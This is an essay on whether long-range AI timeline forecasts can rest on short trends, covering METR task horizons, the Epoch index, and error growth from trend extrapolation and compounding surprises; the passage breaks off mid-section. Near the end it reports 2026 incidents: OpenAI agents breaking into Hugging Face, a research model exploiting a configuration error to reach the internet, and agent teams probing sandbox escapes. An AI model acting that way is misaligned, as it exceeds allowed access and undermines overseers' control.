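# Can long-term AI forecasts rest on short-term trends?

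## The argument and the forecasts it is aimed at

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some decisive level, such as being able to do the work of AI researchers without help. Many of their estimates extend a trend that researchers have measured for only a few years. A well-known example comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of software task that leading models can complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending this trend, they expected models to become able to complete month-long tasks (167 hours of human work) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

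So six years of data support a forecast that reaches about six years ahead. The paper's discussion gives a tighter range, an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (The forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening by the first date and a 90% chance of happening by the second.) Kwa and colleagues also tried the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 on its own, which moved half of the probability into late 2026 and 2027, but they put little trust in that version because only seven leading models fall in the period. They warn that all of these ranges are too narrow, because they account for noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models but leave out most of the uncertainty, which comes from a possible future change in the trend and the chance that results on test tasks don't carry over to real work. A year later, the journalist Timothy B. Lee made a similar calculation in *Why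 it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). He expected week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028 if the pace held.

A forecast's lead time is the time between making it and the date it concerns. Here, a forecast is long-range if its lead time is at least about as long as its supporting trend has held. METR's forecast is long-range for the latest dates it covers, and the variant based only on 2024–2025 data is long-range for all its dates.

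### The argument

There is a general argument against putting much confidence in forecasts like these:

1. Confidence at long range needs one of two supports: a short-term regularity firm enough to carry forward, or a deep understanding of how comparable technologies developed.
2. Without such a support, uncertainty compounds as surprising events follow one another.
3. AI at present offers neither support.
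4. So forecasts of when AI will reach a decisive level should be wide.

This wording is a reconstruction. Several writers hold parts of the argument, for their own reasons, but the whole should not be attributed to any of them. The first and third premises are enough to rule out confidence. If the second also holds, the range of dates should widen as the lead time grows.

Scott Alexander comes close to the first premise in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He writes that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process that produces it. Someone who knows how fast an infection spreads, how often patients recover and how many people can still catch it can forecast the epidemic. Someone who knows none of this should fall back on Lindy's rule, the default assumption that a thing of unknown cause will last about as long again as it already has. Eliezer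 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are stricter about extending trends. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they allow that a line that has been steady for many years will often stay steady for another year or two. Ege Erdil, in Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, also distinguishes two forecasting methods, extending past performance and reasoning from first principles. He thinks the first is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level.

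Alexander's version is looser than the premise in one respect, because he thinks knowing the mechanism would be enough to forecast even a technology unlike any before it. If he is right, a good causal model of AI progress could support a confident forecast without historical evidence. The premise therefore depends on how fast errors grow when forecasters extend a trend, what they can learn from the history of comparable technologies, and how much a causal model adds.

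The second premise owes most to the philosopher Toby Ord. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares a world in which AI transforms society in 2028 with one in which it does so in 2035. By 2035, a burst investment bubble might have eliminated today's leading AI companies, export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and China might have invaded Taiwan. Some of the difference is predictable, and some comes from "random diffusion and chaos". Ord is writing about planning, and he argues that people who expect AI late should prepare for a world unlike the present one. A claim about forecast error also requires that these surprises change when AI transforms society. They might, or their effects on the date might largely cancel out. Seeing which happens over a long period would test the premise.

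On the third premise, Yudkowsky and Soares say bluntly that nobody understands intelligence well enough to predict when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. Alexander grants that forecasters know some things, such as what data centres cost and how they work, but he considers it unclear what intelligence is and why scaling laws (the regular relation between training resources and a model's performance) hold at all. Yet one of the most detailed forecasting efforts, by the AI Futures Project, relies heavily on a short trend. The group, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledges flaws in METR's trend but still calls it the "best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Three disputes bear on this premise: which curve the AI data support, whether the measured quantity tracks the event people care about, and whether causal models of AI progress supply the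 missing understanding.

Ord also reaches this conclusion, mostly from the disagreement among experts. Readers can check it against the record of past long-range forecasts and ask what a forecaster would have to show to justify an exception.

### Confident forecasts and broad ones

A confident forecast puts most of its probability on a narrow range of dates, or puts a probability near 0 or 1 on an event happening by a given date. A forecast can be confident whether its dates are early or late, though people often confuse confidence with timing.

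The usual target is Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027* and probably the best-known proponent of early dates. Ord reports Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, which predates his group's later revisions, for when an AI system would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would have happened by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution has a long tail of later dates, so its peak comes well before its median.

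Ord also sorts the same distribution by US presidential term:

| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| The current term | 28% |
| The next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Any later time | 24% |

A policymaker who planned only for the likeliest term would be wrong about two times in three.

Many people think Kokotajlo predicted 2027. That was his median some years ago, which is why the scenario's title includes that year. By the time the group was writing, his median had moved later, and 2027 served as an illustrative early case. Many media outlets reported it as a precise prediction, and Ord expects critics to treat the forecast as refuted if 2027 passes without the events it describes.

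Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a confident forecast in early 2025. In January he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. In February he gave the date as "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The first part of that statement is compatible with a very broad distribution, but the part in parentheses makes the forecast confident because it leaves almost no probability for the years after 2030. A year later, Kokotajlo still placed roughly half of his probability in those years.

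The two men were not forecasting exactly the same event. Amodei was predicting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's description of such a system, which includes taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It also notes some doubt about whether the prediction refers to the start or the middle of that range of ability. Either way, the target doesn't look easier than Kokotajlo's, so the difference in definition can't explain why Amodei was so much surer.

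### How METR and Epoch AI measure progress

Most of the trend lines in these debates come from two measures. One is METR's task horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The first step is to time people doing the tasks. For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that ranged from about a second to 30 hours. They hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and recorded over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without human timings, they used researchers' estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the current set has 228 tasks, typically with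 about four human attempts each. For 29% of those tasks, the length is based on an expert's estimate because there were no usable timings.

Next, each AI model attempts every task several times, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

*p* = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

In this formula, *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives two numbers for each model: β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the task horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter in the original paper. With only two numbers per model,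 the curve can't bend separately at its two ends. A model that gets better at the hardest tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) concedes.

The last step is to plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and draw a straight line through them. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings. Reaching 167 hours would take another six and a half, so the forecast of month-long tasks extends the line upward by more than half its current height.

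The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because staff who know a code base work faster on it. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

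The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) stops being informative once the leading models score close to the maximum, so the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It links them by comparing the scores of models that have taken several of them. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second test is harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* describes the method, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations, where different pupils sit different papers.

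Epoch AI jointly fits a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* and slope α for each benchmark. The expected score is σ(α · (*C* − *D*)), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but raising capability from 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

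The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Interpreting a value on the index requires converting it back into expected scores on particular tests. Nguyen and Fithian describe a trade-off between the two measures. METR's has an easily understood unit but covers a narrow set of tasks, while Epoch AI's covers many kinds of test but is harder to interpret.

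Neither calculation uses release dates, which are added only when someone plots the results. The regular growth over time is therefore a finding about the data rather than something built into the method. For the same reason, neither method explains why the growth has been regular or what would end it.

### What the trend is supposed to lead to

In 2021, before either measure existed, Holden Karnofsky argued in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that transformative AI is harder to forecast than population or elections. A forecast of when world population will reach 10 billion can extend a long series of direct counts. An election forecaster has a fixed date, hundreds of polls, and a record of how accurate earlier polls were. Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Its forecasters have no agreed quantity that rises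 year by year towards it, must look decades ahead, and have no body of similar past forecasts to learn from.

Karnofsky still saw some hope for forecasting. Water at 150° Fahrenheit shows no bubbles, he points out, but someone watching a thermometer can tell that it will boil at 212°. He hoped to find an underlying quantity, such as the size and cost of AI models, that could be tracked in the same way. He doubted that AI ability itself would work, since experts would dispute any scale used to measure it. He raised the possibility that AI might master whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. This progression is very nearly METR's task horizon, and he thought forecasting from it could be confusing.

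METR and Epoch AI have since defined the vertical axis, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody knows what height on any such graph corresponds to the outcomes people worry about, and that developers find out what a model can do by running it. The plotted quantity may or may not be a good guide to a forecast's target event, such as the automation of AI research. Karnofsky's own forecast was wide, in keeping with his doubts. He gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two in three by 2100.

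### Confident claims that AI is far off

The argument applies equally to someone who is sure that advanced AI is a long way off. That is also a long-range forecast with a probability close to 0 or 1, so it needs the same support. The argument does not count against a forecast merely for having a late median. Ord cites Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work as an example of a late forecast. In 2023, Erdil, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each gave a full distribution for a similar event, and the three distributions overlapped a great deal.

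In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares recall a 1903 *New York Times* article that said a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that timing is hard for their own side to predict too. Leo Szilard, who first foresaw nuclear chain reactions, could warn the American government about atomic weapons in 1939, but he could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

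A forecast that growth will level off is also an extrapolation. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of predictions of runaway technological progress, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%. Modis had called his figure notional, and internet adoption has an obvious ceiling of 100%, which AI ability may not have.

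Fisher and Severini also distinguish two kinds of sceptic. Some make their own long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. Others, whom they call strong sceptics, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology over long periods. The economist Daron Acemoglu leans towards the second group, since he estimated AI's economic effects only for the next ten years and expressed doubt about looking further. A strong sceptic can refuse to give a date, but can't then say that advanced AI is a century away, because that is also a long-range forecast.

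## How forecast error grows when a trend is extended

The argument's first premise allows a confident long-range forecast if some short-term regularity is reliable enough to extend. The easiest trend to forecast is one whose average rate of change and amount of noise stay constant. Even then, forecast error grows with lead time, and it grows faster once the lead time exceeds the length of the historical record.

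In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how much forecast error grows as a trend is extended and checked the result against the costs of products ranging from transistors to beer. They began with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a more general version that applies to many technologies, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, though the percentage varies widely between technologies. Solar modules, for example, became about 10% cheaper each year between 1980 and 2013. Such a decline is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the difficulty is interpreting the years when the cost strays from it.

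### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

The usual method is to fit the line by regression, which treats each departure from it as temporary. If solar modules are unexpectedly cheap one year, the forecast for later years barely moves. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

next year's log cost = this year's log cost + μ + *n*

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Each shock permanently shifts the level, so one unexpectedly cheap year lowers the path for all later years.

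The two assumptions lead to very different error bars. With 50 yearly changes as data, the standard error of a ten-year forecast is only about 2% larger than that of a one-year forecast under regression, but 3.4 times larger under the random walk. Farmer and Lafond could not choose between the two with standard statistical tests, because many of their series had only 15 or 20 points. They preferred the random walk because its cost forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short lead times.

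AI forecasts also depend on whether deviations from the trend fade or last. Kwa and colleagues obtained their two-year-wide interval for when AI will complete month-long tasks by perturbing their data 10,000 times and seeing how the extended line moved. This procedure leaves out any new shocks that accumulate after the last model. Some of the scatter in task horizons is surely measurement error, which fades. But developers build each model on the methods of earlier ones, so a real advance should carry over to later models, as a shock does in a random walk. There are too few models to tell how much of the scatter comes from measurement error and how much from real advances.

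### Two sources of error

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last *m* yearly changes in log cost, which takes *m* + 1 years of data, and extend that average from the latest cost. If *t* is the lead time in years, the expected squared error is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

in units of the squared yearly noise, which the forecaster estimates from the same *m* changes.

The plain *t* in the bracket comes from future shocks, one for each year of the forecast. The shocks are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and their typical total grows only with the square root of *t*. A forecaster who knew the drift exactly would still face this error.

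The term *t*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of *m* noisy changes differs from the true drift by about *K*/√*m* per year. The forecast adds this same error every year, so after *t* years the total is about *tK*/√*m*.

The factor in front of the bracket is needed because the forecaster must also estimate the size of the noise. It is 2 when *m* is 5 and close to 1 when *m* is 50. The formula holds only when *m* is greater than 3.

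The two terms in the bracket are equal when *t* equals *m*, that is, when the forecast's lead time is as long as its record. A forecast that far ahead is long-range, and beyond that point the error in the estimated slope is the larger term. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the formula) in units of one year's noise.

| Lead time | 5 past changes | 50 past changes |
|---|---|---|
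| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 5.4 |

With the short record of five past changes, the error grows fivefold between one year ahead and ten. With the long record of 50 changes, it starts lower and grows about 3.4-fold. The error ten years ahead with the long record is smaller than the error five years ahead with the short one.

The certainty of the estimated drift, or average yearly change, depends on how many years the record covers, and extra measurements within the same years help little. The average yearly change equals the last log cost minus the first, divided by the number of years, so everything in between cancels out. Monthly data would give a better estimate of the noise but leave the drift as uncertain as before. If AI progress behaves like a random walk, testing twice as many models from the same six years would not make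 the estimate of its slope much more certain, except by reducing measurement error at the two ends.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at some past date and then checked against what followed. They collected cost series for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. The remaining 53 covered chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. They set *m* to 5, so each forecast used six years of data. They made all 8,212 forecasts the series allowed and used the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead.

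The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to autocorrelation, the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. They added a parameter θ for the fraction of one year's shock that recurs in the next. Shocks that recur cancel each other less, so at long lead times the squared error rises by a factor of about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Setting θ to 0.63 matches the observed errors well at almost every lead time and makes this factor 1.9. Forecast ranges based on the simple formula would therefore have needed to be about 40% wider.

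Autocorrelation may not fully explain the forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it fitted those errors. When they estimated θ from the cost series, they got an average of 0.25, and a model with that value failed their tests. The errors were therefore larger than the measured autocorrelation can explain. If the underlying rate of improvement changed for some technologies, the higher θ may be compensating for that. Several of the series do contain trend breaks, which the formula ignores but which affect the measured errors.

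The best evidence for extrapolation comes from varying *m*, the number of past years used to estimate each trend. As Farmer and Lafond raised *m* from 4 to 16, forecast errors fell roughly as expected if each technology had a fixed drift. If drifts had changed often, forecasts based only on recent data would have been more accurate. Beyond 16, fewer than a third of the series were long enough to use. The forecasts showed no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead, though at longer lead times progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

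Their fairly long record for solar modules supported near certainty that modules would get cheaper, but much less certainty about how cheap they would be. They had 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when modules cost 82 cents per watt, and forecast 17 years ahead to 2030. With the parameters they report, the median forecast is about 15 cents, and the 95% range runs from about two cents to a little over a dollar. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Leaving out autocorrelation would have cut that chance to about 1%.

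However, the sample may make the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data existed for them, and people are more likely to keep a long cost series for a technology that succeeded. They also dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using each complete series, so a forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. The results barely changed when they removed half of the remaining 53 technologies at random, but that check can't show the effect of technologies that were never in the collection.

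Farmer and Lafond also point to a bias in the other direction. Many of their series use imperfect units. Television sets, for example, improved greatly in quality while their prices fell. This adds noise, and they expect better data would make the forecasts more accurate. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

### Replacing the calendar with a cause

Moore's law relates cost to the date, but time alone does not make anything cheaper. Under an older rule, Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles, about 23% for solar modules. Manufacturers plausibly learn by making things, so Wright's law seems closer to a cause, and one might expect it to forecast better.

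In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the two rules on 51 of the same technologies. They supplied Wright's law with the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. Even so, it did only slightly better than Moore's law, and mainly at the longest lead times, where there were few forecasts to judge by.

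Cumulative production is the sum of all past output, so it smooths out yearly ups and downs. If yearly output grows by about 10% on average, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth rate of output. Cumulative production therefore rises along a nearly smooth exponential, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of time in the data. For solar modules, forecasts based on cumulative production were almost identical to those based on time.

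If cumulative production has always grown at one constant rate and continues to do so, Wright's law gives the same error formula as Moore's law, *t* + *t*²/*m*. Wright's law reduces the second term only if production grew unevenly in the past, because then the forecaster can see how cost responded to faster and slower growth.

So knowing the correct cause of a trend may do little to narrow a forecast while that cause grows steadily, but it helps when the growth changes. If solar production stalled, Wright's law would predict that costs stop falling, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. That advantage depends on production driving costs, which Lafond and colleagues say the evidence has not established, since falling prices also raise demand and hence production. Similarly, plotting AI ability against training compute (the amount of calculation used to train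 a model) may do little to narrow a forecast while compute grows steadily.

### Seven doublings to a work-year

The formula measures lead time in years, and a quantity that doubles every few months can grow many times over in a few years. Defenders of AI extrapolation therefore have a good reply to the general argument. They can say that if the target is only a few doublings away, the forecast is not long-range and needs no special support.

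METR's task horizon provides an example. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will use AI to write software they now buy, reports that the longest horizon in METR's series is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so 16 hours is a reasonable starting point. A skilled person's work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so reaching it would take about seven doublings.

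Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 revision of the measure, gave doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days for fits starting in 2024, 2023 and 2019 respectively. At these rates the seven doublings would take about 1.7, 2.5 or 3.7 years. Each forecast covers less time than the data behind it, so none is long-range. The first two come close because the faster trends would reach the target sooner but are based on much shorter records. The slowest trend has the longest lead time, but also the most data relative to it.

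In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs, and differences in the rate of improvement account for 87% of the variation in noise. They had no prior reason to expect this, and suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations or that investors may trade risk against return. A fast trend therefore doesn't automatically give precise dates. For transistors, the typical yearly shock was about half the size of a year's average progress, so a single shock moved the date of reaching a given cost by about half a year. For memory chips, the typical shock was 0.84 times a year's average progress.

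The last two columns of the next table apply these ratios to the task horizon and ignore autocorrelation. The results are only a rough guide because task horizons measure ability, not cost.

| Start of fit | Doubling time | Data | Lead time | Typical error in date, if as steady as transistors | Typical error in date, if as noisy as memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | about 2 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
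| 2023 | 131 days | about 3 years | 2.5 years | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 2019 | 196 days | about 7 years | 3.7 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |

In the middle row, with the steadier trend, an 80% interval would run from a little over one year ahead to nearly four. This forecast is useful because it makes a work-year horizon very unlikely to be a decade away, provided the trend holds and the doubling time is right. So the reply is strong for a target this close, though it does not justify naming a particular year.

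How far the trend must be extended also depends on the success rate required. At 80% success, the April 2026 model's task horizon falls from 17.4 hours to 3.1 hours, more than nine doublings short of a 2,000-hour work-year. Malo and colleagues extended the trend lines for 80% success and reached a work-year in January 2030 using data from 2023 onwards, or in August 2032 using data from 2019 onwards. Even the earlier date is a long-range forecast, because it lies almost four years beyond the last measured model and rests on little more than three years of data. A 2,000-hour horizon also might not mean that AI could do a year of someone's job.

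Some people extend the reply from task horizons to general intelligence. The LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the pace in METR's January revision as a sign that artificial general intelligence is about three years away at the median. The post also predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Its three-year estimate therefore relies partly on a rate of progress that it predicts will not last.

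The choice of growth rate can shift a forecast by more than its error bars. Malo and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. Extending that trend, they expect a work-month horizon at 50% success around September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. The trend fitted from 2019 reaches the same point in November 2028, nine months after the end of that range. The ranges come from resampling the models, so they reflect how much the dates depend on which models were in the sample, but not the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks or any future shocks.

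Malo and colleagues also ran a hindcast on the AI data. They fitted a line to the leading models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight had longer task horizons than the line predicted, and the median model's was 3.6 times the predicted length. That is nearly two doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The error was this large even though none of the forecasts extended much more than a year ahead.

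The eight models appeared close together and shared many methods, so their misses are not independent tests. But all eight misses lie on the same side of the line, which suggests that its slope was wrong. The rate may have been constant but poorly estimated from the earlier data, an error that *t*²/*m* allows for. Or the rate may have risen, which the formula rules out by assuming the same drift before and after the forecast. Farmer and Lafond note that when the drift can change, squared errors may grow even faster than the square of the lead time.

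## How surprises add up over a long period

The error formula for a steady trend assumes that progress will continue at the same average rate after the forecast is made. The argument's second premise is about events that can break this assumption, such as a new training method, a war or a change in the law. These events can change both how fast AI improves and which further events are likely. If such surprises build on one another, uncertainty should grow faster than the lead time.

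### A simple model of surprises

If surprises arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of *t* years without one is exp(−0.3*t*), which is 55% over two years and 5% over ten. Someone who extends a trend for two years without allowing for surprises will more often than not encounter none, but over ten years they should expect about three.

How much harm a surprise does depends on what it changes. A one-off jump in the level adds the same error whether it comes early or late, but a change in the growth rate adds more error in every later year. If it shifts the rate by *s* doublings a year and comes *u* years before the target date, it will have moved the level by *s* × *u* doublings by then. Squaring this and adding up over all the times at which a surprise might arrive gives

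variance of the level = λ × *s*² × *t*³/3

where λ is the average number of surprises a year, and shifts up and down are equally likely. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the error. Here it grows with the cube of the lead time. In a random walk with a known drift it grows only in proportion to the lead time, and a misjudged drift adds a term that grows with the square.

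Suppose an ability doubles three times a year, close to the pace of METR's task horizon since 2023. Suppose also that there is one surprise every two years on average, and that each one raises or lowers the pace by one doubling a year. The forecaster expects 6 doublings after two years, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, and 30 after ten years, with a standard deviation of about 13. The typical error is therefore about eleven times as large for a forecast that looks five times as far ahead.

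A slowdown delays a forecast date by more than an equal speedup brings it forward. Suppose a target is 30 doublings away and due in ten years, at three doublings a year. If the pace changed after one year, the target would take 14.5 years in total at two doublings a year and about 7.8 years at four. So even when surprises are as likely to speed progress up as to slow it down, the distribution of dates has a long late tail, as Kokotajlo's does. For a target only 6 doublings away, the same surprise would move the date by six months at most.

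Surprises in the first half of the period account for seven eighths of the variance at the end, because their effects have the most time to build up. A ten-year forecast can therefore improve quickly as time passes. After five years, the forecaster has seen those surprises, and the standard deviation of the forecast for the original date has fallen from 13 doublings to 4.6.

The results so far assume that the shifts are permanent. The growth rate might instead drift back towards its old value, perhaps because a new method runs out of easy gains or a shortage of chips ends. The last column of the table assumes that about 63% of each shift has worn off after a year and that the rest keeps fading at the same rate.

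| Lead time | Expected doublings | Typical error if shifts last | Typical error if shifts fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 years | 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 years | 15 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 30 | 12.9 | 2.1 |

The two assumptions are hard to tell apart at one year, but at ten years the typical error under one is six times the typical error under the other. A few years of data may therefore fit both equally well and leave a forecaster unable to say how wide the ten-year range should be.

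The rates and sizes in this example are illustrative. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, which improved with longer records, suggest that lasting shifts are rarer or smaller for most technologies. The model also stops making sense when extended too far, since in about one case in eight the growth rate has fallen to zero or below by the tenth year. Still, it shows that the premise needs surprises that change the rate of progress and have lasting effects.

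### The world in 2028 and in 2035

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord identifies some of these surprises. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, he expects the United States to have the same president, and the field to have the same major players and much the same main technologies. In that case, he would bet on a story like *AI 2027*, in which one company recklessly lets AI systems improve themselves.

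If it arrives in 2035, the president will be someone elected after the next term, and Ord thinks it is hard to predict who that would be or what state the country would be in. Besides a burst bubble and an invasion of Taiwan, he considers China's chip industry, which would have had 13 years to develop under export controls. He writes that the White House considered this risk when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. Unemployment might have reached double digits, and public opinion about AI might have changed accordingly. The core methods of AI might have changed too, since large language models and transformers (the network design behind them) did not exist nine years before he wrote. A pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine also happened in those nine years.

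Most of these changes would affect the date as well as the setting. A burst bubble would cut investment, and a war over Taiwan would cut the supply of chips. Mass unemployment could bring strict regulation. A second large chip industry would add to the world's computing power, and a new core method might speed up progress or make existing hardware less useful. These effects wouldn't all move the date in the same direction, so some would cancel out. But they are large, and several would last for years, as the cubic growth in variance requires.

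Ord's comparison is harder to read as evidence about forecast error because his 2035 scenario assumes that AI didn't transform society in the preceding nine years. If fast progress was likely to begin with, something probably slowed it. A planner preparing for late AI should therefore expect more burst bubbles and wars than someone forecasting 2035 without that assumption.

### Surprises in both directions

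In September 2024, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before giving an answer. This gave developers another way to use computing power to improve a model's performance, by letting it spend longer on a problem. METR's task horizon has doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, and reasoning models plausibly explain part of the difference.

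A trend line fitted before then could not allow for them, but some people saw the idea coming. According to *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 looks like* correctly anticipated chatbots and chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. So what counts as a surprise depends on the forecaster. But even someone who expected the technique would have found it hard to know how much it would change the pace and for how long. If the gains from training models to reason run out once that training takes up a large share of computing budgets, reasoning models will belong in the table's last column.

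The surprises of 2026 went the other way. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and that it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September it paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments,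 and it fixed the flaws they found.

In November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before starting and that no incident had prompted the delay.

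Taken as simple delays, these are small. At a doubling time of 131 days, OpenAI's two pauses together amount to about a fifth of a doubling, and Anthropic's six weeks to about a third, whereas the median model in Malo and colleagues' hindcast missed its predicted task horizon by nearly two doublings. A delay at one company also need not slow the field. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival can soon take the lead. And because METR plots models by release date, a delayed release can slow the measured trend even if the company is already using the model internally.

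The lasting changes may matter more. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and that stricter security had already delayed frontier research. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed in October without internet access. Changes like these slow every later project a little while they remain, though the effect could shrink as the companies get better at working under the new rules.

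These events also depart from the simple model because they were not independent. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident and again after it confirmed Astra's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presented his November essay as the second part of a September essay that called for a slowdown.

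Linked surprises can make a forecast's error larger or smaller than the model predicts. If they come in pairs that push the same way, but their total number stays the same, the typical ten-year error in the example rises from 13 doublings to 18. If the second of each pair soon undoes the first, most of the error disappears. There are signs of both patterns in 2026. One incident led to another round of restrictions, and fast progress provoked caution that then slowed it.

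### Multiplying the steps

People often argue for compounding in a different way, by listing everything that has to go right. If an outcome needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 80% each, it is 11%.

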